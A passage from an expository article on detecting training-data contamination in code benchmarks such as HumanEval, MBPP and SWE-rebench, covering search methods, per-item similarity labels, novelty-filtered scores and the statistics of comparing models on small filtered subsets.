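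A model can fail an item even when the match is genuine. StarCoderBase, a family of models trained on the Stack, failed this item by writing a loop that adds up the numbers from 0 to n − 1. Riddell and colleagues suggest that understanding the description is the harder part. The match they print has no description, so a model could have trained on it without learning which problem it solves.

Printing matches may spread the answers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, traced some contamination to blogs and papers that quote benchmark items as examples. A public record for the series item would put the problem statement next to a working solution, a pairing that the printed match lacks. This hardly matters for MBPP, which already publishes both, but it would matter more for a benchmark that keeps its solutions private.

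A record could instead point to the match without reproducing it. Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, gives each piece of code a permanent identifier computed from its content. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes how such an identifier leads to the original repository, its history and its authors. People could still look up the code, but the record would not put another copy of the answer on the web.

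### Searching by edits and structure

Riddell and colleagues searched for one reference solution at a time:

1. Slide a window as long as the solution through every file, one character at a time, and compute the edit similarity at each position.
2. Keep the 500 programs with the highest edit similarity.
3. Compare the syntax tree of each of the 500 with that of the solution, using Dolos.
4. Give each program the higher of its two scores, and take the best of these as the item's score.

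They did this for 500 MBPP items and all 164 HumanEval items, in the Stack files and in 95 GiB of GitHub code from the Pile. For MBPP and the Stack alone, the window moves through about 30 trillion positions (500 items times 60 billion characters).

Comparing syntax trees for every program would have been even slower. Riddell and colleagues estimate that searching the Stack's Python files for MBPP would take 520,000 CPU hours, or about 1,000 hours per item, so they used a shortlist of 500 programs. They chose that length partly because, for 95% of MBPP items, the 500th program scored below 72 on edit similarity, too low for the texts to look alike.

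The search found perfect matches for between 3.6% and 20.8% of items, depending on the benchmark and the corpus:

| Benchmark | The Pile | The Stack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP | 18 of 500 (3.6%) | 104 of 500 (20.8%) |
| HumanEval | 20 of 164 (12.2%) | 31 of 164 (18.9%) |

Riddell and colleagues released the files with their matches, so other researchers can build labels for these two benchmarks without repeating the search. A new benchmark would require sliding the window through the whole corpus again.

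### Searching by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues did most of their heavy computation before looking at any benchmark item. They cut Olmo 3's training text into chunks of up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) and computed an embedding for each chunk. They included all the data from the later training stages, but only a 1% sample of the much larger pretraining data. Embedding this text, about 260 GB in total, took about two days on eight H100s, Nvidia processors for AI work.

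They then searched for each item in four steps:

1. Embed the item and compute its cosine similarity to every chunk.
2. In each of the five training datasets, keep the 0.1% of chunks with the highest similarity.
3. Take 100 of these, either the closest or a random sample, and have a language model judge whether each one is a duplicate.
4. Have a stronger model recheck the pairs that the first judge accepted.

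The judge's output already resembles a record. For each pair, it includes whether the texts are duplicates, how they are related, how confident the judge is, and why. One pair involves MBPP item 297, which asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into one plain list. The reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists and reverses the result at the end. The matching training text uses a function that calls itself on each inner list. The two programs share little text or structure, so the edit-and-structure search would probably not have scored them highly.

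When the researchers checked the 100 closest chunks in each dataset, they found a duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the Codeforces problems. Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have one.

The results depend heavily on how many candidates the judge is given. The closest chunk was a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP problems but only 28.4% of Codeforces problems. A chunk can rank first because it shares a topic or story with the item, while a real duplicate in different words ranks lower, so giving the judge more candidates makes it more likely to find a duplicate.

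If every candidate for every Codeforces problem had a 28.4% chance of being a duplicate, independently of the others, checking ten candidates would find a duplicate for 96% of the problems (1 − 0.716^10). The actual figure is 76% after checking a hundred. Lower-ranked candidates must therefore be duplicates less often, or some problems must have many duplicates and others few or none, and probably both are true. Some of the increase from checking more candidates may also come from the judge's false alarms. A record with no match therefore also needs a field for the number of candidates checked.

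The label also needs the share of the corpus that the search covered. If the pretraining data contains k duplicates of an item, a random 1% sample includes at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99^k, which is 1% for one duplicate and 63% for a hundred. A search of the sample is therefore likely to find very common problems but miss the only page that contains the solution to an unusual one.

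For MBPP, the number of matches is more informative than the closest match. About 40% of the chunks in the top 0.1% were duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. At that rate, a dataset of two million examples, the size of Olmo 3's largest fine-tuning set, would contain about 800 duplicates of each item. A label with only "duplicate found" would therefore be the same for every item in the benchmark.

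Covering all of the pretraining data would take roughly a hundred times as long, or about 200 days on the same eight processors, and Spiesberger and colleagues did not have the budget for this. Judging also adds to the cost, because 468 Codeforces problems with 100 candidates from each of five datasets make 234,000 pairs. To reduce this cost, they trained two smaller open models to imitate the judge. On pairs held back from training, the MBPP model found 89% of the duplicates that the judge had accepted, and the Codeforces model found 84%. About 3% of their positive answers were wrong. These rates measure agreement with the judge, so the smaller models may also have learned its mistakes.

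Once somebody has computed the corpus embeddings, labelling a new benchmark only requires searching for the closest code and judging the matches. This is the main practical advantage of embeddings over sliding a window through the corpus for every solution.

### Which part of the item matched

A match can involve the problem statement, the solution or both, and these differ in how much they reveal. The 2026 audit in *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* is one of the few to separate them. Its benchmark tests whether a model can find the right code in a collection, given a question in Russian. The audit compared the benchmark's 3,413 question-code pairs with the training set the same researchers had built for their own model. Overlap was highest in a part made from a catalog of ready-to-use code.

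| What matched | Catalog part (530 items) | Whole benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solution only | 14.15% | 7.47% |
| Question only | 6.60% | 1.05% |
| Both | 2.08% | 0.32% |
| Any match | 22.83% | 8.85% |

The 22.83% is 121 items. In 75 of them, only the code matched, and the researchers attribute much of this to standard code that recurs in many 1C programs. In 35, only the question matched, and those questions were all short generic titles. Both matched in the remaining 11, but the question and the code may have matched two unrelated training examples, since no complete pair had an exact copy in the training data. A reader who saw only the 22.83% could easily think that the model had seen the answers to more than a fifth of the questions.

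Matches on general web pages are often more serious than matches in GitHub code, because a quiz page tends to give the answer right below the question, while code on GitHub often has no problem statement near it. Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the matches they had found for 24 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reading or mathematics. In DCLM-baseline, a large collection of filtered web text, 82.6% of the matching questions appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% appeared without an answer. In an unfiltered web crawl from early 2025, the shares were 58% and 30.2%.

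Searches also cover different parts of a benchmark item. Riddell and colleagues looked only for solutions, and Xu and colleagues only for questions or passages. Di and colleagues compare task descriptions, after reducing each one to a short plain sentence. For example, a HumanEval function header about brackets becomes an instruction to determine whether a string of parentheses is correctly bracketed. This reduces the effect of differences in wording, but the search could still miss a solution that appears in the corpus without a description. A record should therefore show whether an empty entry means that no match was found or that no search was done.

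### What a survey of 83 benchmarks found

Most benchmark builders will not run large-scale searches themselves, but they may be able to reuse existing ones. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) checked 83 software engineering benchmarks against the training data of StarCoder, a code model trained on the Stack. The search covered Python, Java and C/C++ and required 1.7 trillion comparisons between benchmark items and training files. MinHash flagged about 6,700 pairs that shared enough two-word runs to be possible duplicates. Two people then labelled each pair, with a third settling disagreements, and confirmed 1,950 as duplicates.

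On average, 4.8% of a Python benchmark's items had a duplicate, compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C/C++. Much of the Python average comes from QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs with one bug each. All 40 had a duplicate because StarCoder's training data included a copy of the whole benchmark from GitHub. The other 35 Python benchmarks average about 2.0%. QuixBugs also raises the average for program-repair benchmarks, which is 12.5% with it and 1.5% for the other eight.

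Zhou and colleagues conclude that leakage is generally minimal and that benchmarks with little or no leakage are suitable for reliable evaluation. The second claim goes too far, because their method is poor at finding short functions. They found duplicates for only 4 of 974 MBPP items (0.4%), whereas Riddell and colleagues found perfect matches for 20.8% in training data from the same source. Most of the gap probably comes from what each study compared. Zhou and colleagues compared items with whole files and required a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7, which a short solution in a long file cannot reach. False alarms in the structural search also explain some of the gap.

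The method works better for items about as long as a file. Zhou and colleagues found duplicates for 53 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (10.6%), which they attribute to GitHub issues in the training data. Their survey reports a single figure for all duplicates, but here too it would help to know which part matched. A copy of the repaired file contains the gold patch, whereas a copy of a user's bug report makes the task familiar without containing the patch.

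One of the published percentages also seems wrong. The survey lists 108 leaked items among the 10,000 in APPS, a collection of programming problems from contest and practice websites, and gives the ratio as 10.8%. It should be 1.08%, unless the search covered only a tenth of the items. Errors like this are easier to find and correct when every item has its own record.

Zhou and colleagues published versions of all 83 benchmarks without the leaked items, so readers can compare these with the originals to see which items had a confirmed match. Eight of the 20 repositories with the most duplicates had "leetcode" in their names, after a website with practice problems for programmers. Checking repository names is an easy first step in looking for matches.

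### Shared search indexes

Another way to reduce the work is to search an existing index. The smallest kind is a Data Portrait, which Marone and Van Durme introduced in *Data Portraits* (2023). It uses a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a string, the program uses several hash functions to pick positions in the row and sets the bits there to 1. To look up a string, it checks the positions the same functions pick. If any of these bits is 0, the string was never stored. If all of them are 1, it probably was, although other strings may have set the same bits by chance.

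*StarCoder* (2023) describes a portrait of its model's training data, built from 50-character strings. The portrait takes up 26 GB, about 3% of the size of the data. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a portrait of about 70 GB for the successor corpus. A portrait can't show the matching file, so both projects also have a full search index.

*Model See, Model Do* (2026) comes close to the labelling proposal. It used the newer portrait to label pairs of buggy and fixed code snippets by whether each version appeared in the Stack v2. According to the study, a portrait can miss text that is in the corpus because the filter stores strings only at regular intervals, so a short snippet can fall between them.

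How often a portrait misses a copied snippet depends on the snippet's length. Suppose the filter stores consecutive, non-overlapping 50-character strings. A copied passage is then certain to contain a complete stored string only if it has at least 99 characters. The series solution has 96 with the usual indentation, so the portrait would miss a single copy 6% of the time. A one-line MBPP solution such as `def smallest_num(xs): return min(xs)` has 36 characters and could never be found on its own. Portraits are therefore of little use for a benchmark of short functions, but they should work reasonably well for long solutions and gold patches.

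Xu and colleagues built an index for much larger collections. The index stores the text in a compressed form that still allows exact searches and takes up 44% of the original's space. Search time doesn't grow with the length of the text, but it does grow when the index is split into many pieces. Counting how often a short string occurs takes less than half a second, and counting a string of 1,000 characters takes up to 25 seconds. Anyone can search the index through a website or from their own software.

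By the time their paper appeared at a conference in November 2025, Xu and colleagues had indexed 83 TB of text in 99 days on one machine with 128 processor cores. That is about 304,000 core hours, less than the estimate for a structural search of the Stack's Python files for a single benchmark, even though the text is more than a thousand times larger than those files. But the index finds only exact copies, with matching capitalization.

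The project also uses its searches to label items. For each question, it takes every 50-character string that starts at the beginning of a word and computes the share that occurs in the corpus. An item is "clean" if the share is below 20%, "dirty" if it is at least 80%, and "suspicious" in between. These thresholds mean little for very short questions. The MBPP prompt "Write a function to find the n-th rectangular number." has 53 characters and contains only one such string, so its share can only be 0% (clean) or 100% (dirty).

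### How long a label stays valid

Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* publishes the share of dirty items in each benchmark and repeats the search as new data arrives. Much of this data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. The table shows the results for two code benchmarks and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Corpus | MBPP | HumanEval | GSM8K |
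| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Pile | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DCLM-baseline | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Common Crawl 2025-05 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Common Crawl 2025-08 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Common Crawl 2025-13 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| Common Crawl 2025-18 | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Common Crawl 2025-21 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 74.2% |
| Common Crawl 2025-26 | 1.4% | 0.0% | 7.3% |

The share of GSM8K found in three successive crawl snapshots went from 0.7% to 74.2% to 7.3%. Perhaps the crawler reached a few pages containing most of the dataset only in the second snapshot. A label based on the first snapshot would have been correct for that snapshot but useless for a model trained on the second.

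The figures can fall because every snapshot is a separate crawl. A developer who combines snapshots keeps every match from each one unless a filter removes it. A recorded match therefore stays valid as long as the corpus keeps the text, but a "no match" label may become false when the corpus grows. Benchmark builders would have to repeat the search regularly, especially for items with no recorded match.

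(The low figures for MBPP and HumanEval do not conflict with the much higher ones from the Stack. The monitoring system looks for exact problem statements on web pages, while Riddell and colleagues looked for similar solutions on GitHub.)

### Labels for models with secret training data

The companies behind the strongest models do not release their training data, so a label based on an open corpus can only be a stand-in. Results from Riddell and colleagues give a rough test of how well one corpus stands in for another. For HumanEval, 16 of the 20 items with a perfect match in the Pile also had one in the Stack. For MBPP, only 2 of 18 did. Since 20.8% of all MBPP items had a match in the Stack, chance alone would give about 4 of the 18, so a match in the Pile did not help predict a match in the Stack for MBPP.

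(The correct number for MBPP must be at least 3, because their lists of items with ten or more matches have three in common: the smallest number in a list, the number just below n, and the count of true values. This doesn't change the conclusion.)

Labels transfer more safely between models that share training data. Zhou and colleagues point out that developers built WizardCoder and OctoPack on top of StarCoder, so StarCoder's training data is part of their training history too. They think their findings probably also apply to DeepSeek-Coder, because its developers collected and filtered GitHub code in a similar way. This argument is weaker because the results for MBPP differ so much between two corpora that both draw on GitHub.

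When a training corpus is secret, a match in an open corpus at least shows that the material was publicly available, but the absence of a match shows much less. Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed corpora to contain more semantic duplicates than Olmo 3's corpus does, because they are larger and because developers now often generate reworded versions of existing texts as training data. Those versions may never appear on the web, so an outside search could miss them.

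*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* concludes that no method can trace a model's output to training data that its developer keeps secret. It calls for developers to release the data or, failing that, an index that outsiders can query. Such an index would be enough to label benchmark items if it covered all of the data and could find more than exact copies.

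## Reporting scores on the novel part of a benchmark

Once every item has a similarity label, anyone with the item-by-item results can leave out the familiar items and average over the novelty-filtered subset that remains. Let s_i be the similarity of item i to its closest match in a corpus, and let r_i be the share of attempts at the item that pass. The filtered score at threshold t is

F(t) = (sum of r_i over the items with s_i ≤ t) / (number of items with s_i ≤ t)

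The full score is a weighted average of the scores on novel and familiar items. If a developer publishes the full score, the filtered score and the share of items removed, readers can therefore work out the score on the familiar items too. (Other filters look for signs of memorization in the model's output and need no corpus.)

The method comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. OpenAI had tried to remove benchmark items from the training data, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The team instead scored GPT-3 on a "clean" subset of each benchmark, which left out items that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. A clean score well below the full score would suggest that contamination had inflated the result. On most benchmarks the two scores were almost the same.

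Comparing the clean score with the full score understates the gap between flagged and clean items, because the full score includes the clean items. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the filter flagged 29% of items, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean subset than on the whole test. Its score on the flagged items must have been about 7 points above the full score (3 × 71/29), and so about 10 points above its clean score. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, so the GPT-3 team suspected that the flagged items were easier. The team warned that a clean subset may differ from the full benchmark in ways other than exposure. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) repeats the warning for a model whose training corpus was almost five times as large as GPT-3's.

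### What filtering did to HumanEval and MBPP

Riddell and colleagues applied three increasingly strict filters to code benchmarks. They tested StarCoderBase, which was trained on the Stack, and Pythia and CodeGen-NL, which were trained on the Pile. The table gives the percentage of items that the largest version of each model passed.

| Benchmark and model | All items | No perfect matches | No matches above 90 | No matches above 80 |
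| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval, StarCoderBase | 30.5 | 22.6 | 15.2 | 20.0 |
| HumanEval, Pythia | 9.8 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| HumanEval, CodeGen-NL | 14.6 | 8.3 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| MBPP, StarCoderBase | 41.6 | 33.8 | 32.5 | 29.7 |
| MBPP, Pythia | 17.8 | 17.0 | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| MBPP, CodeGen-NL | 19.6 | 18.4 | 17.4 | 16.5 |

Every score is lower after filtering, but StarCoderBase's HumanEval score falls by half and then rises under the strictest filter. The three filters leave 133, 99 and 60 of the 164 items, of which the model passed 30, 15 and 12. The score rises because the last step removed 39 items, of which the model had passed only 3. A developer who chose a threshold of 90 would report 15.2%, and one who chose 80 would report 20.0%, for the same model and corpus.

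On MBPP, StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia shrinks from 23.8 points to 13.9 under the strictest filter. Riddell and colleagues suggest that a large part of the gap between models may come from contamination. The HumanEval results give less support to this, because the lead shrinks only from 20.7 points to 18.3 and the ratio of StarCoderBase's score to Pythia's rises from about three to about twelve.

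The comparison is also flawed on both benchmarks, because Riddell and colleagues filtered the items for each model against that model's own corpus, so the models were scored on different items. On MBPP, StarCoderBase's 29.7% is an average over 246 items, while Pythia's 15.8% is an average over 443. Some of the change in the lead could come from this difference.

### One subset per model or one for all

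A separate subset for each model makes sense for measuring how well that model handles problems that are new to it. It keeps as many items as possible, and adding another model to a leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores. For comparing two models, it is better to use the items that are novel for both.

The published counts for StarCoderBase and CodeGen-NL on MBPP are enough to calculate how excluding items with a perfect match in the Stack changes their scores. CodeGen-NL passed 98 of the 500 items, including 12 of the 104 with a perfect match, so it passed 86 of the other 396, or 21.7%.

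| Items | StarCoderBase | CodeGen-NL | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 500 | 41.6 | 19.6 | 22.0 |
| Each model's own novel items (396 and 482) | 33.8 | 18.4 | 15.4 |
| The 396 without a perfect match in the Stack | 33.8 | 21.7 | 12.1 |

Also removing the items with a perfect match in the Pile would leave about 380 items, and the lead would still be about 12 points. Scoring the models on separate subsets makes the lead look larger here than it is on shared items. CodeGen-NL did badly on the items that the Stack contains, so removing them raises its score.

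A common subset gets smaller with every corpus added. The loss is minor for HumanEval, where 133 items have no perfect match in the Stack, 144 have none in the Pile, and 129 have none in either. But if five corpora each ruled out a random fifth of a benchmark, only about a third of the items would remain (0.8^5 = 0.33). Building the common subset also requires searching every model's corpus, which is impossible if even one developer keeps its training data secret.

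If developers publish their results item by item, they don't have to choose between scoring each model on its own novel items and scoring a group of models on the novel items they share. Each developer can report the first score, and others can compute the second.

### How many novel items a comparison needs

Filtering leaves fewer items, so chance plays a larger role in the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible items. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score on such a sample and the score on the whole pool, is then

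SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

for a score p on n items with one attempt each. For StarCoderBase's 20% on 60 HumanEval items, this is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 60), or 5.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval goes from about 10% to 30%. The rise from 15.2% to 20.0% under the strictest filter is well within what chance could produce.

Comparing two models is harder because both scores have an error. Suppose two models take a benchmark with 100 familiar and 100 novel items:

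| | Familiar items | Novel items | All items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Model B | 70% | 50% | 60% |

The full scores are tied, while the filtered scores put model B ahead by 10 points. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of this difference is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.07

or 7 points. The 95% interval runs from −4 to 24 points, so these results don't establish that B is better on novel problems. With 200 novel items, the standard error would be 5 points and the interval would just exclude zero. Even that is a weak test. If B's true lead is 10 points, 200 items would reveal it only about half the time, and it would take about 380 to reveal it 80% of the time. HumanEval has 164 items before any filtering.

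In the same results, model A's score drops by 40 points from familiar to novel items, and model B's drops by 20. The difference between these drops is 20 points with a standard error of 9.3, so its interval, from 2 to 38 points, excludes zero. It is reasonable to conclude that A's score depends more on familiarity, though the data don't establish which model is better at novel problems.

Pairing by item is a way to get more out of the same items. The calculation above would also apply if A and B had taken different tests of equal difficulty. In fact they attempted the same items, and both models tend to pass the easy ones and fail the hard ones. A paired analysis looks at the difference between the models on each item, so only the items that exactly one of them solved count for either side. If u is the share of such items and d the difference between the scores, the standard error is

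SE = √((u − d²) / n)

The table gives three ways in which A could pass 40 of the 100 novel items and B 50.

| Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Standard error of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 7.0 points |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 5.4 points |
| 35 | 5 | 15 | 4.4 points |

In the first row, the models' results are unrelated and pairing gains nothing. In the last row, they mostly agree on which items are hard, and 100 items are enough to show that B's lead is unlikely to be chance. At that level of agreement, about 150 items would reveal a true 10-point lead 80% of the time, instead of 380. More generally, if the two models' scores vary equally across items, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, which doesn't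 follow from Miller's formula.)

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much pairing helps across more than 100,000 pairs of models. As a rule of thumb, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of a single score, so pairing helps about as much as doubling the number of items. For model B's 50% on 100 novel items, that standard error is 5 points. On the full HumanEval, two models with scores around 50% must differ by 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired test, and by 8 points in a paired one.

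Running each model several times also reduces noise. A model that passes an item on one attempt may fail it on the next, and in most of Wang's paired comparisons this variation contributed more noise than the choice of items. With pairing and averaging over many attempts, a difference of 2 to 4 points on HumanEval is enough to tell two models apart. Repeated runs are useful for a filtered subset because an old benchmark has a fixed number of novel items. Miller calculates that if the items' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two attempts per item reduce the variance of a model's score by a third and four attempts by half, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of items.

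Related items provide less information than the formulas assume. Miller found that the correct standard error for one reading test was three times the simple one because many questions were about the same passage. Tasks from the same software project could have a similar effect. SWE-bench takes its 2,294 tasks from only 12 projects, so a filter that removes most tasks from a few projects may reduce precision more than one would expect from the number of items.

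The calculations are easy, and *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that does them from a table of item-level results. Getting such a table for two models is often harder. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-rebench* offers item-level results for 6,271 repository tasks, but for only one system, so the dataset alone doesn't allow a paired comparison.

### Scores by similarity band

A filtered score depends on the cut-off. Reports can instead divide the items into bands by similarity and give a score for each band. Readers can convert the filtered scores that Riddell and colleagues published for StarCoderBase on HumanEval into band scores by subtraction.

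| Best match in the Stack | Items | Passed | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 31 | 20 | 65% |
| Above 90 but below 100 | 34 | 15 | 44% |
| Above 80, up to 90 | 39 | 3 | 8% |
| 80 or below | 60 | 12 | 20% |

The model did much better on items with a match above 90 than on the rest, but showed no advantage on items with a match between 80 and 90. This is what one would expect if a score of 80 to 90 mostly means that two short programs share some Python boilerplate. The 12-point difference between the two lowest bands has a standard error of about 7 points, so it may well be noise.

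In an older study, *On the Reliability and Explainability of Language Models for Program Generation*, Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight small models on tasks such as repairing Java code and translating between C# and Java. They compared each test input with every input in the known fine-tuning set and grouped the results into bands by the highest similarity found. They measured similarity with BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of four words and ranges from 0 to 1. On a set of short buggy Java methods, CodeT5+ got about 10% of items right when the similarity was below 0.2 and nearly 25% when it was above 0.8.

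However, accuracy fell again for inputs that appeared word for word in the training set. Liu and colleagues think this may be because dataset builders usually remove items whose input and solution both match a training example. The remaining exact matches would then pair a familiar input with a different solution, and a model that recalled the training example would get them wrong. Their bands group items by input similarity, so the highest band includes both items where recall helps and items where it hurts.

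They also computed scores after removing items with a similarity above 0.6. For translation from C# to Java, this removed 61% of the items and lowered CodeT5+'s accuracy from 70.6% to 53.1%, which implies about 82% on the removed items. On one set of Google code reviews, it removed the same share of items, but another model's accuracy rose slightly, from 11.8% to 12.6%. An answer to these tasks counts as correct only if it is identical to the developer's code. This probably rewards familiarity more than running tests would, because a model that has seen a project's code is more likely to choose the same names and layout.

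Guo and Huang (2026), in *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs for quantum computers and tested whether it does better when the prompt includes a short plan of the program's structure. An output counts as correct if its structure agrees with the reference program in every field they check. They report the comparison under four views of the overlap between training and test data. In the test data they drew on, 8.5% of items were verbatim copies of training items and another 74.5% were variants of a training problem. They deliberately included more unseen problems in their evaluation set than a random sample would have.

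| Items included | Number | Without a plan | With a plan | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100 | 55.0% | 78.0% | 23.0 (13.0 to 33.0) |
| Problem appears in some training split | 80 | 60.0% | 82.5% | 22.5 (12.5 to 32.5) |
| Problem absent from the splits used for training | 46 | 50.0% | 73.9% | 23.9 (8.7 to 39.1) |
| Problem absent from every split | 20 | 35.0% | 60.0% | 25.0 (0.0 to 50.0) |

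Both scores are more than 20 points lower on the 20 most novel items than on the 80 familiar ones, but the benefit of the plan is almost the same in every row. A filter can therefore change the scores a lot without changing the comparison. That outcome is more likely here than for models from different companies, because both versions of the model were trained on the same problems. With only 20 items in the strictest view, the interval is too wide to tell whether the benefit really stays the same.

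The views in the table overlap, which hides a difference among the 46 problems that were not in the model's training splits. Of these, 26 appear in other splits of the source data that Guo and Huang did not use. Subtracting the rows gives scores on these 26 of 61.5% without a plan and 84.6% with one, slightly above the 59.3% and 81.5% on the 54 problems the model had trained on. The 26 were as new to the fine-tuned model as the other 20, so novelty alone doesn't explain the low scores on the 20. Separate bands would have shown this without any subtraction.

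Scores for bands are less precise because each band contains fewer items. If HumanEval were divided into four equal bands, the score in each could have a standard error of almost 8 points. For a small benchmark, it may be better to fit a curve that relates the chance of passing to similarity, since this uses all the items. For a larger one, bands are easier to read and don't assume a particular shape. A curve that assumes a steady rise, for example, would not fit the fall in the pass rate at exact matches.

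### Release dates as a novelty filter

The easiest way to find novel items is to check their publication dates. A problem that first appeared after a model's training cutoff can't have been in its training data word for word. This check needs only each item's publication date and each model's cutoff date. It doesn't require searching the training data, so it also works for models whose training data is secret.

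*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces between May 2023 and May 2024 and tagged each with its contest date. Users can choose a date window and see every model's score on the problems in it. If a developer hasn't published a model's training cutoff, the benchmark uses the model's release date. A DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse on those published since November 2023, its stated cutoff.

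For a fair comparison, the window has to start after the latest training cutoff among the models. Starting it in September 2023 leaves 349 of the 511 problems. This is another form of common subset, and the model with the newest training data determines its size.

Date windows also become outdated as models are trained on newer data. *Beyond Retrieval* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) builds its code-search benchmark from two releases of LiveCodeBench, the newer of which ends in April 2025. A model with training data from after that date can't get a novelty-filtered score from either release.

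Xue and colleagues also tested how much familiar wording matters by changing the names, stories and examples in the problems while keeping the underlying task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then did worse on the older release but about the same on the newer one, as one would expect if only the older problems were in its training data. Gemini 3 Flash did worse on both. This could be because both sets were in its training data or because the new wording was harder to follow, although people checked that the new versions were equivalent.

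Each new problem also needs good tests. LeetCode keeps its official tests secret, so Jain and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write programs that produce test inputs. According to *CodeElo* (2025), tests rebuilt this way are often weaker than the originals, which experienced contestants design to catch wrong solutions. Weak tests can therefore inflate scores on new problems too, as they did on HumanEval.

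SWE-rebench is the best-documented date-windowed benchmark for repository-level tasks. Its paper describes an automated pipeline that collected more than 21,000 Python tasks from GitHub. In its announcement, Nebius, the cloud company that runs the benchmark, promises frequent updates and the same software setup for every model. Harbor, a site that distributes agent benchmarks, lists 860 tasks from the public leaderboard. They come in monthly batches, and each task has a prepared software environment in which the project's tests can run. Building these environments is a large part of the upkeep, because every project needs the right versions of its dependencies.

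The SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard lets users set the start and end of the window and marks a result in red if some of the tasks are older than the model. The February 2026 window has 57 tasks from 46 repositories. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4% and the open model GLM-5 with 62.8%. Running Claude Opus 4.6 costs $1.12 per task, and the other entries with a published result cost between $0.08 and $4.91.

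The leaderboard gives Claude Opus 4.6's score a standard error of 0.66 points, which is far too small for conclusions about novel tasks in general. It apparently reflects only how much the score varies when the model attempts the same tasks again. That variation is small because, in five attempts at each of the 57 tasks, the model solved 34 tasks every time and 17 never. A different set of 57 tasks could change the score much more, and the formula above puts the standard error from the choice of tasks at about 6 points. The top 22 of the 34 entries are within 9 points of each other, so their order is weak evidence of which is best. Comparing entries task by task would separate some of them, but this requires each entry's result on every task.

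Larger windows are the obvious remedy. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that the update for March to May 2026 has 110 tasks and that the benchmark is moving from monthly updates to larger batches. With 110 tasks, a score of 60% has a standard error of 4.7 points. But larger batches take longer to collect, so more of their tasks may be older than the newest models by the time a batch is complete. This was already a problem in February, when all 57 tasks were older than the leaderboard's version of GPT-5.4, dated March 5, 2026. The model's training data very likely ends well before its release, but without a published cutoff, outsiders can't tell whether the tasks are novel.

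A date window also doesn't prevent leaks during the test. By the time a model attempts a task from February, the developers' fix is public on GitHub. SWE-rebench therefore turns off web search for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. A third agent, Junie, has no such setting, so SWE-rebench checked by hand that Junie hadn't used the web beyond the task's own repository.

### New problems that resemble old ones

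A new problem can still be a semantic duplicate of an old one. Contestants regularly notice such duplicates, and *CPRet* (2025) describes a search for their complaints in discussion threads on Codeforces and Luogu, a Chinese programming site. Experienced programmers checked about 5,000 candidates and confirmed around 700 duplicate pairs. In the closest kind, a correct program for one problem solves the other unchanged.

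The study then took 388 LiveCodeBench problems released after September 1, 2024 and measured each one's highest similarity to an earlier problem, using an embedding model trained for this purpose. The models' average pass rate rose from each similarity band to the next higher one. The pattern was strongest for problems of medium difficulty. Pass rates were low for hard problems and high for easy ones at every level of similarity.

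The bands also affect comparisons between models. On problems unlike any earlier one, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini did far better with high reasoning effort than with low. The gap narrowed as similarity increased and nearly vanished between 0.80 and 0.90. A score on a date-filtered set with many familiar problems would therefore understate how much the effort settings differ on unfamiliar ones. *CPRet* suggests that weaker models can solve familiar problems using memorized patterns. Some of the narrowing could also be a ceiling effect, since two models that both pass almost everything can't be far apart. The study measures similarity to published problems, not to any model's training data, so it doesn't establish that the models had seen the older problems.

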